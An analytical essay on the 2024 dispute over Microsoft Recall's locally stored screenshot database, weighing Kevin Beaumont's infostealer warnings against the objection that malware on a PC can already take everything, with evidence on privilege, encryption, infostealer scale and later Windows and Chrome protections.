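# Kevin Beaumont, Microsoft Recall and the objection that an attacker with local access has already won

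## What Recall stored in 2024 and who could read it

Microsoft Recall is a Windows 11 feature that saves a screenshot every few seconds and lets the user search what has appeared on the screen. In May 2024, shortly before its planned release, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont warned that ordinary password-stealing malware could copy this whole record from a PC in seconds. Some commentators answered that malware running on a PC can already take anything on it, so Recall changes little.

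Beaumont writes about computer security on his blog, DoublePulsar, and on the social network Mastodon. He worked briefly at Microsoft in 2020, according to The Verge, as quoted in Birchtree's *Windows Recall seems like it may actually be a security mess*. He was a senior threat intelligence analyst there, according to HITB's *Ex-Microsoft security expert torches Windows' new 'Recall' feature*. He rejected the suggestion that he was a former employee with a grudge and pointed to a post in which he had just praised Microsoft's new emphasis on security.

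### The record on the disk

Microsoft presented Recall on 20 May 2024, in *Introducing Copilot+ PCs*, as the main feature of a new class of laptop with a chip for running AI models on the device. It compared Recall to photographic memory, saying that users could find a half-remembered email, chat or web page from whatever cue came to mind. A preview was due to start on 18 June, the day the first of these laptops went on sale.

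Beaumont and the Ars Technica reporter Andrew Cunningham therefore had to test unfinished software on hardware that Microsoft did not support. Beaumont got Recall running on a PC that lacked the special chip. Cunningham's *Windows Recall demands an extraordinary level of trust that Microsoft hasn’t earned* describes a similar trial on a small computer made for developers, using a tool that switched Recall on in a pre-release build of Windows. Cunningham independently confirmed how easily someone with access to the PC could find and open the raw data.

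Beaumont's *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* describes how Recall stored what appeared on the screen. Every few seconds, Recall took a picture of the screen, which Microsoft calls a snapshot. Software on the PC then extracted the text from the picture by optical character recognition (OCR), without needing an internet connection. Recall saved this text as plain text in a SQLite database in the user's own folders. SQLite is a free and very common format that keeps a whole database in a single file, and almost any program can query it. The file was in a folder named CoreAIPlatform inside AppData, the directory where Windows programs store each user's settings and working data.

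The Recall database stored text from the screen, sorted by application, along with the websites the user had visited and small actions such as minimising a window. Other companies' programs could add their own information through a programming interface. Beaumont put several days of this data at about 90 kilobytes, whereas a single snapshot in Cunningham's trial, on a 2560×1440 screen, took up 500 or 600 kilobytes. The snapshots were ordinary image files, saved on the disk without a file extension, and any web browser could open them.

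On a PC with 256 gigabytes of storage, the default settings left room for a couple of dozen gigabytes of snapshots, or about three months of use. At the sizes Cunningham measured, that is more than 40,000 snapshots. Beaumont's post refers to everything the user has "ever" viewed, which is too strong if Recall deleted the text along with the old snapshots. On Mastodon, Beaumont referred to the last three months, which fits the default limit better.

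Recall did not store copy-protected films or private windows in Edge. Zac Bowden wrote in Windows Central's *How Microsoft promises to keep Windows Recall data safe on Copilot+ PCs* that it could not capture private sessions in Chrome, Opera or Firefox either. But Beaumont found that it recorded Firefox even in private mode, and Cunningham reported that pages from private windows in some browsers ended up in the database. Bowden wrote before he had a Copilot+ PC to try, so the two hands-on reports deserve more weight for that month's build.

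Recall also kept things that the user had meant to be temporary. If someone deleted an email, or a Signal message expired on schedule, the snapshot and its text remained until the user removed them in Recall. Microsoft acknowledged in its FAQ that the feature would not hide passwords or financial account numbers. Most password fields show only dots, however, and Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Recall AI update* (2024) limited the problem to apps that leave the password visible as the user types. "Keylogger", the word Beaumont used in early criticism that TechFinitive's *Microsoft Recall* reported, is therefore a loose description, because Recall captured what was on the screen and not what was typed. Snapshots would still include bank balances and medical letters, which are not masked on screen.

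Microsoft called Recall an "optional experience", and a spokesperson told Fortune's David Meyer (2024), in *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows’ incoming Recall AI feature*, that buyers could opt in or out from the start. Meyer found that a buyer who did not click through the Recall settings during set-up got a PC that saved snapshots. Beaumont described this as on by default. This matters for the security argument because the people least likely to change a setting are often the most likely to install something harmful by mistake.

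### Access, privilege and encryption

Whether a stranger could read this record depends on how they reach the PC and what Windows then allows them to do, so "access" covers several situations.

A thief who steals a laptop has physical access to it, and so does a partner or relative who shares the owner's home. The thief usually finds the computer locked, but the partner or relative may know the PIN. Several early critics had such people in mind. Meyer quoted the security specialist Eva Galperin: "I’ve got some news for Microsoft about how domestic abuse works."

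Most criminals work remotely, persuading the user to open an attachment or install a fake program that lets their software run on the victim's PC. Security people call this local code execution, which can confuse newcomers because the person controlling the program may be on another continent. The program collects files and sends them out over the victim's internet connection.

Such a program's permissions determine what it can read. Windows normally gives a program the rights of the user who starts it, so malware running as that user can open the same files the user can, including most of those in the user's AppData folder. Administrator rights also let a program change the system and open other users' folders on the same PC. Before granting them, Windows asks for confirmation through a prompt called User Account Control (UAC). Beaumont pointed out that Microsoft does not treat this prompt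 as a security boundary, its term for a separation that it commits to defend and whose bypasses it counts as vulnerabilities. The SYSTEM account, which Windows uses to run its own services, has higher privileges than an administrator.

Accounts differed on how much privilege an attacker needed to steal Recall data. Bowden wrote that reading it required an administrator account with system-level access. Beaumont denied this twice, first in a correction to the security podcast Risky Business, which had mentioned SYSTEM rights, and then in his long post, where he said that even administrator rights were unnecessary. He saved the explanation for a later article to give Microsoft time to act. Cunningham's published demonstration used a second administrator account. After signing in and clicking through one UAC prompt, he could see every snapshot and the database belonging to the first user. A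 few days later, Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) agreed with Beaumont and described the theft as trivially easy without administrator access. The required privilege affects how many kinds of malware could steal the data without an extra step. Even if administrator access were needed, a single click on a familiar prompt would be weak protection for a user whom an attacker has already fooled.

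Microsoft's main reassurance was that Recall's snapshots were encrypted. This encryption covered the whole disk. According to Windows Latest, PCs with the Home edition of Windows used Device Encryption, and those with the Pro and Enterprise editions used BitLocker. Both are encryption at rest, which prevents a thief who removes the drive and connects it to another computer from reading its contents.

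Once the owner has started the PC and signed in, Windows holds the key and decrypts each file for any program with permission to open it, so malware running under the owner's account gets the same readable text as a word processor. This was not new in 2024. Shirley Radack (2007), in *Using Storage Encryption Technologies to Protect End User Devices*, a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explained that full disk encryption protects a computer that has not been booted and "provides no protection" afterwards, when the operating system takes over the job. She also listed malware, theft of the device and snooping by another user as separate threats; disk encryption deals with theft. Beaumont made the same point about Recall, saying that encryption at rest helps if somebody comes to the house and steals the laptop, which "isn’t what criminal hackers do".

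Many attackers run infostealers. The Australian government's *Information Stealer Malware Advisory* (2024) defines an infostealer as malware that collects information from a victim's device, including user names and passwords, card details, cryptocurrency wallets, local files, and browser data such as history and cookies. Some cookies keep a user signed in to a website, so a thief who copies one may not need the password. According to ITPro's *Infostealer malware*, the program automatically searches the PC for these items and sends them to a server that the attacker controls, and they then often go on sale in an online shop for a fairly small price. Beaumont worried that the makers of such programs would add the Recall database to the items they search for. On Mastodon he named RedLine, a well-known infostealer that takes the passwords saved in a browser, and wrote that the same kind of program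 could now take months of a person's activity in one file.

### Microsoft's claim about physical access

Two days after the announcement, the BBC's *UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots* reported Microsoft's assurance that a hacker would have to gain physical access to the device, unlock it and sign in before reaching any saved screenshots. The same day, Meyer quoted Microsoft's statement that, given the security features built into Windows, "an attacker would need to get physical access to the device". Axios' *New Microsoft AI PC feature faces a privacy conundrum* (2024) repeated the claim on 24 May, but contradicted it a few lines later by noting that a hacker could still use trojan malware, which is disguised as something harmless, to get at the data.

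Beaumont had by then looked at the files. He wrote on Mastodon that the user and any program acting for the user could read the database, and added, "It 100% does not need physical access and can be stolen." In his long post, he said that the BBC's journalists had been quoting Microsoft in their report and that Microsoft was wrong. Tsai's *Privacy of Windows Copilot+ Recall* reproduces a shorter reply in which Beaumont asked how hackers would get the database out and answered, "Very easily, I have it automated."

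Beaumont was right on this question, and Microsoft's statement is hard to defend on any reading. The requirement to be present, unlock the device and sign in fairly describes what disk encryption and a sign-in screen demand of a laptop thief. Malware does not have to meet it, because the owner has already unlocked the PC and signed in. Microsoft accurately said in the same statement that the protection for Recall data was "the same as for anything on the endpoint", an endpoint being a PC or other device at the user's end of a network. This meant that a searchable log of three months had about as much protection from the user's own programs as an ordinary file saved in Documents.

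Beaumont could show that Microsoft was mistaken about physical access without answering the objection that malware on a PC can already take everything. Microsoft's assurance implied that a remote attacker could not get the Recall data at all. People who raise the objection accept that a remote attacker can get it, but doubt that this makes the victim much worse off.

### From announcement to delay

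The episode took less than four weeks. Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024. By 22 May, the UK Information Commissioner's Office was making enquiries, and the Irish Data Protection Commission, Microsoft's main privacy regulator in the European Union, had asked for information. In the days after the announcement, Beaumont began a Mastodon thread in which he called Recall "essentially an infostealer" built into Windows, and published a first blog post, *How the new Microsoft Recall feature fundamentally undermines Windows security*. His long question-and-answer post, with the results of his own trials, followed at the end of the month. Willison (2024) linked to it on 1 June, in *1st June 2024*, and Cunningham's article came out within the week.

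Microsoft gave way on 7 June, announcing in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Users would have to enrol in Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in by face, fingerprint or PIN, and prove they were present before they could search or view their timeline. Snapshots would remain encrypted until then, and Microsoft had now encrypted the search database too.

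The last of these changes most directly addressed the flaw in the May design. Radack's 2007 bulletin had explained that if one sign-in opens both the computer and the encrypted files, the files normally lose their protection as soon as the user logs on, whereas a separate check keeps them protected until the user asks for them. Recall in May relied on the single sign-in, and Microsoft was now promising a separate check. Microsoft also promised to encrypt each user's snapshots separately, so that even an administrator could not do what Cunningham had just done and view another person's.

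On 13 June, Microsoft added a note at the top of the same post saying that Recall would go first to the Windows Insider Program, whose members test unfinished versions of Windows, in the following weeks. Microsoft had planned to release it as a preview on all Copilot+ PCs when they went on sale on 18 June. The version that Beaumont and Cunningham had examined never reached ordinary buyers, and by late September Microsoft had described a reworked design in its *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024).

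## The objection that malware on a PC can already take everything

The best-known wording of the objection comes from Beaumont himself. He wrote his long post as questions and answers, and one imagined questioner protests that once a hacker can run code on a PC, "it’s already game over". Beaumont based the questions on comments he had seen online, and he thought that some of the commenters were waving the problem away. The phrase is therefore his paraphrase of people he disagreed with, and not a quotation from a named opponent. A more careful statement of their argument would run as follows:

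1. To steal Recall data over the internet, an attacker must first get a program running on the victim's PC with at least the victim's own permissions.
2. Windows lets such a program open whatever the victim can open, including documents, browser history and saved passwords. The program can also log keystrokes and take screenshots of its own.
3. An attacker who can reach the Recall database can therefore already get most of what is worth stealing.
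4. So Recall adds little harm, and the effort should go into keeping malware off the PC.

The first two points describe the Windows of 2024 fairly well. According to *Recall*, a June 2024 blog post on the Windows security model, systems of this kind separate users from one another but do not separate a single user's applications. The third point is weaker because it assumes that the same malware could find most of Recall's contents elsewhere on the PC. Beaumont challenges this assumption by arguing that malware can use Recall to take a record of the past quickly and on a large scale.

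### The principle in security practice

This argument had a long history, much of it at Microsoft. In 2000, as eWeek recounts, Scott Culp wrote an article for the company that became a classic of computer security, *10 Immutable Laws of Security*. Under the first law, once an attacker has persuaded a user to run a malicious program, "it's not your computer anymore". Culp explained that the program can do anything "up to the limits of what you yourself can do", such as open every document, send the user's keystrokes to a website, or install a back door that lets someone control the PC remotely. He told readers not to expect a patch from any software company, because such problems "result from the way computers work".

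Culp used the words "game over" under his second law, which concerns an attacker who can alter the operating system itself. His sixth law covers administrators, who can undo almost any protection on a machine. A program with an ordinary user's rights can do neither.

For many home users in 2000, running a program meant giving it full control of the computer. This was true of any program run on Windows 98 or Windows Me, according to Microsoft's *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1*. Windows NT 4.0 had a sound security model, but people who ran it as an administrator lost the benefit. Microsoft later softened the first law in *Ten Immutable Laws Of Security (Version 2.0)*, where the computer is "not solely your computer anymore".

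Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than 30 years, applies the same principle to vulnerability reports sent to Microsoft. He files many of the bad ones under a line from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which *No, You Are Not Getting a CVE for That* (2025) quotes. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.) Two characters are trapped behind a sealed door, and one has thought of a way out, but "it rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway". Chen's point is that a report of an attack that works only from inside the hatchway doesn't establish how the attacker got in.

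A typical case is Chen's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2013). Someone had reported that creating a file with a particular name in a particular directory could force the machine to restart. Chen agreed this was a bug and promised a fix, but did not accept it as a security vulnerability, because only administrators could write to that directory.

The closest precedent for Recall is a post about saved passwords that Chen published under the same title in February 2023. He was answering one report that a program stored passwords in the Windows Credential Manager without encrypting them first, so that any other program running as the user could read them, and a proposal in another that Windows require administrator rights before releasing them. Chen replied that only the user can read their own saved passwords, so the attacker must already have "gained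 total control over the user". The programmer Scott Hanselman came to the same conclusion about the Windows password vault. He published a few lines of code that print its contents and denied that this exposed a flaw, since the user had saved the passwords and code running as the user could fetch them. He did admit that it feels uncomfortable when getting them looks so easy.

Chen's answer about the passwords applies almost unchanged to the Recall database. He was still rejecting such reports in July 2026, when he compared one to calling a door lock insecure because it opens from the inside. He had forgotten that he had already written about the same mistake, and he attributed the lapse to how often such reports arrive (Chen, 2026). A few months earlier, Microsoft had reasoned similarly about Recall when it declined to treat a new method of intercepting the data as a vulnerability, according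 to PC Perspective's *Stealing Your Data Via TotalRecall Reloaded Is A Feature, Not A Bug?* (2026).

Microsoft applies the principle in its published servicing criteria for Windows. The company decides whether to issue a security update based on whether a flaw crosses a security boundary or defeats a security feature that it has committed to defend, and whether the flaw is severe enough. Its list of boundaries includes the separation between users but not the UAC prompt.

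Chen judged bug reports by whether an attacker had gained a power he lacked before. That is a sensible way to sort reports of flaws in existing programs, and by that standard the objectors had a good case. But Beaumont wanted Microsoft to rework a new feature before releasing it, and Chen's test doesn't help a designer decide how much new material to put where every program can read it.

Not every operating system leaves all of a user's data open in this way. *Recall* gives the example of macOS, where System Integrity Protection keeps some folders closed even to an administrator. Researchers have bypassed it over the years, but it generally works. Windows already used isolated processes to guard some passwords and biometric data, though apparently not large collections of user files. Microsoft could have chosen stronger protection for Recall, so the appeal to "the way computers work" is weaker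 than it was in 2000.

### The precedent of Mimikatz

Microsoft had used this reasoning before, with bad results. In 2011 the French programmer Benjamin Delpy told the company that Windows kept an encrypted copy of a user's password in memory, along with the key to decrypt it. Microsoft replied that an attacker would need a machine that was already compromised.

The reply was accurate, but Delpy realised that an attacker could use passwords from one compromised machine to enter uncompromised machines on the same network. In May 2011 he released Mimikatz, a program that extracts the passwords. Attackers used it that year against DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued security certificates for websites, and later against the German parliament. The destructive NotPetya malware combined a version of the technique with another exploit, EternalBlue. In 2013 Microsoft added a way to turn off the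 vulnerable feature in Windows 8.1, and it turned the feature off by default in Windows 10.

The episode counts against the objection because the machine did have to be compromised already, but that was a poor reason to leave the passwords where they were. Microsoft had considered only the compromised PC, while the passwords on it also gave access to other machines. The parallel with Recall is loose because Mimikatz gave attackers credentials they could use at once, whereas most of what Recall stored was ordinary text and pictures. An attacker would have to search these for something that gave access to another account.

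### Who held which version

Bowden made a mild version of the objection in early June 2024, in Windows Central's *Microsoft should recall Windows Recall*. He accepted Beaumont's finding that the database was readable whenever the user was logged in, but found the outrage "somewhat overblown". He wrote that all of a person's files are unencrypted while the PC is in use, and that most people do not worry constantly about malware scraping their documents, pictures and synced cloud folders. He added that Recall was optional and showed a taskbar icon while recording.

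Bowden still wanted Microsoft to encrypt the data, for "peace of mind". This request is hard to reconcile with his comparison. If encryption could protect Recall data on a PC in use, malware on that PC would not necessarily get everything, and Microsoft had a real choice to make. Otherwise, encryption would offer only false peace of mind. His remark about what people worry about is also weak evidence, since infostealers take files from people who never worried about them. Tsai replied to Bowden that Recall would also expose deleted and unsaved material.

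A commenter on Tsai's blog argued more broadly that somebody who can access all the files on a PC can also install a keylogger and record the screen, so it makes little difference if they can read the text the user saw earlier. This argument is harder to answer than Bowden's because it covers things the user never saves as a file. Another reader objected that keyloggers and screen recorders may need higher privileges than the user has. That may be true of some, but Culp had listed monitoring keystrokes among the things a program can do with the user's own rights. The same reader made a better point, that a keylogger cannot record what the user typed before it was installed.

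Paul Thurrott, who has long written about Windows, made the objection most forcefully. In *Microsoft, Please Address the Recall Concerns Immediately* (2024), he wrote that readers could ignore any argument that begins with someone signing in to the PC with administrator privileges, in person or remotely. He argued that a PC on which that can happen has more urgent problems than Recall. He also considered critics' test results moot because they had extracted Recall from unfinished software and used administrator access to turn it on. Their PCs were unsupported and lacked the protections of the new Copilot+ models, such as Microsoft's Pluton security processor.

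Thurrott was right that a pre-release build on the wrong machine may not behave exactly like the finished product. But the protections he described (a secured Microsoft account, Windows Hello sign-in and disk encryption) keep out a thief or a stranger at the keyboard. They do not restrict a program that the owner starts after signing in, and he did not explain how a better security processor would. Microsoft also announced on 7 June that it was adding encryption to the search database, which it would have had little reason to do if the new hardware had already solved the problem.

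### Whether an attacker needed administrator rights

Thurrott's first argument works only if the theft began with administrator access, which Beaumont denied. In early June Bowden still described a system directory that required special rights, but now added that an attacker could easily write software to ignore the restriction.

The Windows security researcher James Forshaw explained how both descriptions could be partly right. His post of 3 June, *Working your way Around an ACL* (2024), was about getting into the protected folder where Windows keeps installed apps. An ACL, or access control list, is the set of rules that determines who may open a file or folder. In the post he assumed that Windows reserved Recall's database for the SYSTEM account, though he said he had not set Recall up himself. Two days later he added a correction saying that he had been wrong to think Recall secure and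 that the same trick worked on its files.

The trick depends on how Windows checks access requests. Every running program has an access token, which records whose program it is and what it may do. Windows let a program open the Recall files only if its token also included the identity of a particular Windows component. An ordinary program started by the same user lacked that identity, so Windows denied it access. This probably explains why the folder seemed to Bowden to need special rights.

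Forshaw described two ways to bypass the check. A program could copy the token of AIXHost.exe, a Recall process that carried the right mark, and use it to open the database. Or it could rewrite the files' access rules, with "no admin required", because the user owned the files. The second method relies on a general Windows feature that lets people who have locked themselves out of a folder replace its access control list if they own the folder. Chen (2024) had mentioned this feature in an unrelated post in January.

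The method soon appeared in TotalRecall, a tool that the security researcher Alexander Hagenah had released on 4 June to copy the Recall database and snapshots and search them for words such as "password". The changelog in ssun3's copy of *TotalRecall* (2024) shows that on 6 June Hagenah added a step that changes the folder's permissions with a standard Windows command, and thanked Forshaw for it. Hagenah ran the tool on a rented cloud machine, and his sample output does not show whether his account had administrator rights, so his test does not separately prove that an attacker could do without them. Forshaw's explanation is stronger evidence because it follows from the ordinary rules of file ownership. It also agrees with Beaumont's earlier report and Ars Technica's later verdict.

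Beaumont was therefore right about privilege. Malware running as the user could read the files, so Thurrott's rule about administrators does not answer his warning. The finding matters less for Bowden and the commenter on Tsai's blog, who had already assumed that malware could do this. It even helps them in one respect. If the user owns the database, a program that reads it is doing something the user is entitled to do, as in Chen's post about saved passwords.

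### Access from another account

That defence does not address the separate claim in Beaumont's post that another account on the same device could read the database. Microsoft had said that only the user could access the data, and Beaumont replied that he could demonstrate otherwise.

If the second account was an ordinary one, this was a failure by the objectors' own standard. They argue that malware gets whatever its victim can get, and Culp's first law sets the same limit. If a teenager installs a fake game on the family PC, the attacker should get the teenager's files but not the parents', because Windows separates users. If the game can also read three months of a parent's banking and email, the attacker has crossed a new boundary. Chen could reject the complaint about saved passwords because only the user could read them.

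Beaumont did not say what rights his second account had. Cunningham's second account belonged to an administrator, and Forshaw's methods explain only how a user's own programs could open that user's files. The public evidence therefore shows that an administrator could read another person's Recall data, but not whether an ordinary user could.

An objector can accept the administrator's access and still maintain the objection, since under Culp's sixth law an administrator can get past any protection on the machine. Microsoft's assurance was still false. The objection is also about malware, so it doesn't help someone whose partner set up the household PC and kept the administrator account. The partner only has to click the UAC prompt, without breaking into anything or using a malicious program.

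## Beaumont's reply: speed, scale and a record of the past

Beaumont answered the "game over" objection in a few sentences of his long post. He did not deny that malware can take a great deal from a PC, but he argued from what criminals do in practice. Their infostealers scrape stored credentials automatically, because there are too many victims to examine one by one, and the criminals resell the results in online marketplaces. Recall, he wrote, would let them automate "scraping everything you’ve ever looked at within seconds". Beaumont was concerned with what is worth a criminal's while across a hundred thousand PCs, which Culp's first law does not cover because it describes what a program could do on one.

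### How infostealers work

Police operations and research since 2025 support his account of the scale. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* reports more than 394,000 Windows PCs infected with a single infostealer, Lumma, in the two months to 16 May 2025. That November, an international police operation took down another infostealer, Rhadamanthys, and two other kinds of malware. Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) put the number of infected computers in the hundreds of thousands. Help Net Security's *Rhadamanthys infostealer operation disrupted by law enforcement* quotes Europol as adding that these computers held several million stolen credentials and that many of their owners had not noticed anything.

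The trade recovers quickly from these raids. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports that the authorities neutralised 326 servers and recovered 27 million sets of stolen data in June 2026. The infostealer StealC lost servers that month but was running again by the autumn, and police dismantled more than 100 of its new servers in November. *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators found about 6.4 million login credentials that StealC and two other malware families had taken from more than 40,000 victims. That is an average of up to 160 per victim, which almost certainly means that the malware copied stores of saved passwords instead of waiting for people to type them.

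Criminals package what they take from each PC as a "stealer log". *Tracking What Works* (Ruellan, 2026) counts more than 110 million logs shared on underground platforms over five years. Ruellan used 53,896 of them, from the summer of 2025, to trace how the victims became infected. Most infostealers arrive disguised as something the user wants, such as cracked software or a game cheat, often with instructions to switch off security protection first. In the campaigns that imitated software, more than 60% of infections came within the first ten days.

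*Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) reports that access to a victim on Genesis Market, a criminal marketplace, had a median price of 5 US dollars. At that price, spending an afternoon reading one person's email isn't worth a seller's time, so sellers need material that a program can sort.

One doubt about Beaumont's argument is that three months of somebody's screen text is worth little to a thief who has no easy way to search it for something he can sell. Search tools and language models partly remove that doubt. Ruellan recounts that in 2025 she and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to read the screenshots in stealer logs and work out how each infection had happened. Criminals could use similar software to look for bank balances.

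Beaumont's reply mentioned only stores of credentials, which somewhat understates what infostealers already took. Lumma also searched for documents and VPN settings, according to heise online's *Almost 400,000 PCs infected*. But Recall would have given infostealers far more screenshots. They typically take one when they infect a PC, while a PC with Recall could already hold more than 40,000.

### The Defender test

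Beaumont also reported running an off-the-shelf infostealer on a PC with Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's security product for businesses. Defender detected the malware but took more than ten minutes to start its automatic clean-up, and by then the Recall data was "already long gone".

This was a single test, and Beaumont did not publish enough detail for others to repeat it. He did not name the malware, describe his method or give Defender's settings. The settings matter because a stricter configuration might have blocked the program before it ran. Elsewhere in the post he wrote that criminals could easily modify infostealers to collect Recall data, but he did not make clear whether he had modified this one.

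Other evidence on how well security software stops infostealers is suggestive at best. *Infostealers a threat that is still largely too stealthy* (2023) reports that the French publication LeMagIT examined more than 66,000 logs from the RedLine infostealer, each listing the security products on the victim's PC, and concluded that those products performed poorly. Every log came from a successful theft, however, so the logs can't show how often the same products prevented one.

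Even if the result is typical, an objector can reply that the victim's saved passwords would have been stolen in the same ten minutes. The delay matters more when copying the Recall database is compared with surveillance. A keylogger that Defender stops after ten minutes has captured only ten minutes of typing, but a program that has copied the database by then has given the attacker three months of screen text, which removing the program does not recover.

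### How long the copying takes

Beaumont's claim of "within seconds" can be checked with rough arithmetic. He gives a figure of 90 kilobytes for several days. If "several" means three to seven and the database grows steadily, three months of text comes to between one and three megabytes.

Microsoft's *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space* gives a default allowance for the pictures of 25 gigabytes on a PC with 256 gigabytes of storage, rising to 150 gigabytes on a PC with a terabyte or more. If each picture takes up 550 kilobytes, the middle of Cunningham's range, 25 gigabytes holds roughly 45,000 pictures, or 500 a day for three months. The times below assume an upload speed of 20 megabits per second and malware that can use all of it.

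| What the malware sends | Approximate size | Upload time |
|---|---|---|
| Three months of text | 1–3 MB | About a second |
| 100 selected snapshots | 55 MB | 22 seconds |
| An average day's snapshots | 275 MB | Nearly 2 minutes |
| All snapshots on a 256 GB PC | 25 GB | Nearly 3 hours |
| All snapshots on a 1 TB PC | 150 GB | Nearly 17 hours |

The 90-kilobyte figure is the least reliable input. It is only enough for about 15,000 words of uncompressed English, which seems low for several days at a screen, and Beaumont's remark that the database "compresses well" suggests he was giving the compressed size. But the conclusion doesn't depend on it much, because even if a busy user's text took up ten times as much space, the upload would still finish in about ten seconds.

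"Within seconds" is true only of the text, not the full set of pictures, so "everything you've ever looked at" is too strong. The text leaves out photographs, diagrams and anything else that the software could not read as words.

But an attacker would not need every picture. In ten minutes, the length of the delay in the Defender test, the same connection could carry about 1.5 gigabytes, or five days of snapshots. A program could also search the text first and send only the matching pictures. Hagenah's TotalRecall could already search for words its user chose, so this would have taken little extra work.

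### What a keylogger misses

Recall would let an attacker take a record of the victim's activity from the three months before the infection. A commenter on Tsai's blog thought that a keylogger and a screen recorder would do as well, and they would for anything the victim does after the infection. But an attacker would have to keep them running unnoticed for three months to collect as much.

That record would include the deleted and unsaved material that Tsai mentioned in his reply to Bowden. One of Tsai's readers gave the example of the QR code a website shows when someone sets up an authenticator app. The code contains a secret from which the app generates login codes. Most people scan it once and never see it again, but anyone with a picture of it can generate the same login codes until the user resets the secret. The text database would not contain the secret if it appeared only as a QR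 code, but a thief could find the snapshot by searching for the words around it, such as an instruction to scan the image. The thief would still need the password, which infostealers already collect.

Bruce Schneier's *Personal AI Assistants and Privacy* collected a comment in the first week that makes the same point about security practice in general. Much of what people see on a screen is safe from later theft because the PC never stores it, and a lot of security planning depends on that remaining true. A banking site can encrypt its connection and sign the customer out after a few minutes, but neither step helps if the PC has saved the account page to disk.

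Recall can also expose the messages of someone who does not use it. If two people set their messages to disappear and one of them has Recall, that person's PC keeps both sides of the conversation. A reader of Cunningham's article observed that excluding the messaging app from Recall on one PC does not prevent this, because the other person would have to exclude it too.

In *Prepare for AI-Powered Super Breaches*, M.G. Siegler granted that attackers can already install malware that does this kind of spying, but thought Recall would make it easier on a large scale because every PC running it would have the same target. Willison similarly stressed that malware could now go after a single file. On this view, Recall matters even if all its contents exist elsewhere on the PC, because the malware's author has to write the code for collecting them only once. A participant in the forum thread *Microsoft's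 Recall* conceded that more complicated methods could often get the same information, but said that it now came "packaged neatly".

Tsai's version is the stronger answer to the objection because it challenges the assumption that malware could find most of Recall's contents elsewhere. If a message has expired and no other copy exists, an attacker can't recover it from a PC without Recall. Siegler's version shows that theft would become easier, but an objector can accept that and still doubt that the difference is large, since infostealers already work so well.

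Recall could even have helped an attacker who planned to stay on the machine. Cunningham noted that it was easy to watch new entries arrive in the database. Malware could therefore have read what Recall recorded instead of running its own screen recorder, which security software might notice.

### What the same malware could already take

Much of a person's past is already on the PC. An email program may hold years of correspondence, and people keep tax returns and scanned passports in ordinary folders. Browser history lists the pages they visited, with dates, and a stolen cookie may open a webmail account whose archive goes back much further than three months.

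The technology site OSNews acknowledged that browser history and similar records exist but said they are often harder to search than Recall's and easier for the user to clean or hide. That is fair, though being able to clear a browser history does little for someone who has never done it.

The harm that Recall adds to a malware infection therefore varies greatly between users. It may be small for someone who keeps every email and stays signed in to everything. A therapist who reads case notes through a website that saves nothing locally has much more to lose, as does a person who uses disappearing messages to plan an escape from a violent partner. Bowden's comparison with ordinary unencrypted files fits the first user fairly well but the other two badly.

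A victim can change a stolen password and sign out of every session, which makes the thief's copies useless, but has no comparable remedy once somebody else has read a medical letter or a private conversation.

### Chrome's attempt to protect cookies

In July 2024, the same summer as the Recall dispute, Google tried to stop malware running as the user from stealing Chrome's cookies, which would have had little point if such malware could always take everything. Chrome had protected its cookies on Windows with a built-in encryption service that gives the key to any program running as the user, so an infostealer only had to request it. Chrome 127 introduced App-Bound Encryption, which uses a separate service with SYSTEM privileges to protect the key and check that the program requesting it is Chrome.

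Google said that malware would now have to obtain SYSTEM privileges or insert its own code into Chrome to steal cookies, and that security software could more easily detect either. It did not promise an end to cookie theft.

By late September, the makers of several infostealers, including Lumma and StealC, were advertising ways around the new protection. In October, Hagenah published a tool that decrypted the protected data. It needed administrator rights, whereas ordinary user rights had been enough before, and Google took this as evidence that the attack had become harder.

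Guarding the key does not stop every attack, either. *User Profiles* (2025), a study of the folders where browsers keep personal data, describes one that works without it on browsers built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome. The browsers encrypted each cookie but did not tie the encrypted value to the website it belonged to. A program able to change the cookie database could copy YouTube's cookies and label the copies as belonging to the attacker's site. When the user next visited that site, the browser would decrypt the cookies and send them to the attacker.

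Google had made theft more laborious and more conspicuous, although the objectors can point to how quickly infostealers adapted. By treating a PC as either safe or lost, they overlook this kind of partial protection. Microsoft could have attempted something similar for Recall in May 2024, when it was designing a new data store and didn't have to repair one that millions of people already used.

### Customer data on staff screens

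Beaumont's most ambitious claim was that Recall would lead to "AI powered super breaches". Employees of an insurance company look at customers' records all day. If their PCs ran Recall, he argued, criminals could collect those records from the employees' screens and assemble them into a database for sale, without breaking into the company's own systems. The company might not know it had lost anything. Siegler worried about this more than about theft from individuals, and suggested that Microsoft keep Recall out of companies at first.

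A clerk who opens 50 customer files a day, to use an invented but plausible figure, would see about 3,000 in three months, or fewer if some customers call twice. A breach of a million records would be serious, but an attacker would need to infect several hundred such clerks' computers to collect that many, either widely within one company or gradually across many companies.

An attacker would also need to sort the records. Beaumont wrote that the data was "already consistently structured". That was true of the database's tables, but they held whatever text the clerk's screen had shown, with one customer's address next to another's claim number. An infostealer on the same PC might also get the clerk's login to the customer system, which could expose far more people than the clerk had ever looked up.

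Using a stolen login, however, leaves traces in the company's own logs, whereas copying a Recall database from a clerk's PC does not. Investigators normally work out what a breach exposed from the systems an attacker could reach. If they still had the PC, they could also read the Recall database and see what it contained, although the list might be long. Another comment in Schneier's collection therefore goes too far in predicting that the lack of traces would make it "impossible" to establish what had been exposed.

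Companies could also turn Recall off by policy. Beaumont objected that they had to, because it was on by default on business PCs too. Siegler thought one careless IT manager at a firm that handled credit cards would be enough to cause harm. The prediction depended on that default and on a database that any program could read, and Microsoft abandoned both before Recall reached ordinary offices.

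## The redesign and the 2026 dispute over what counts as a vulnerability

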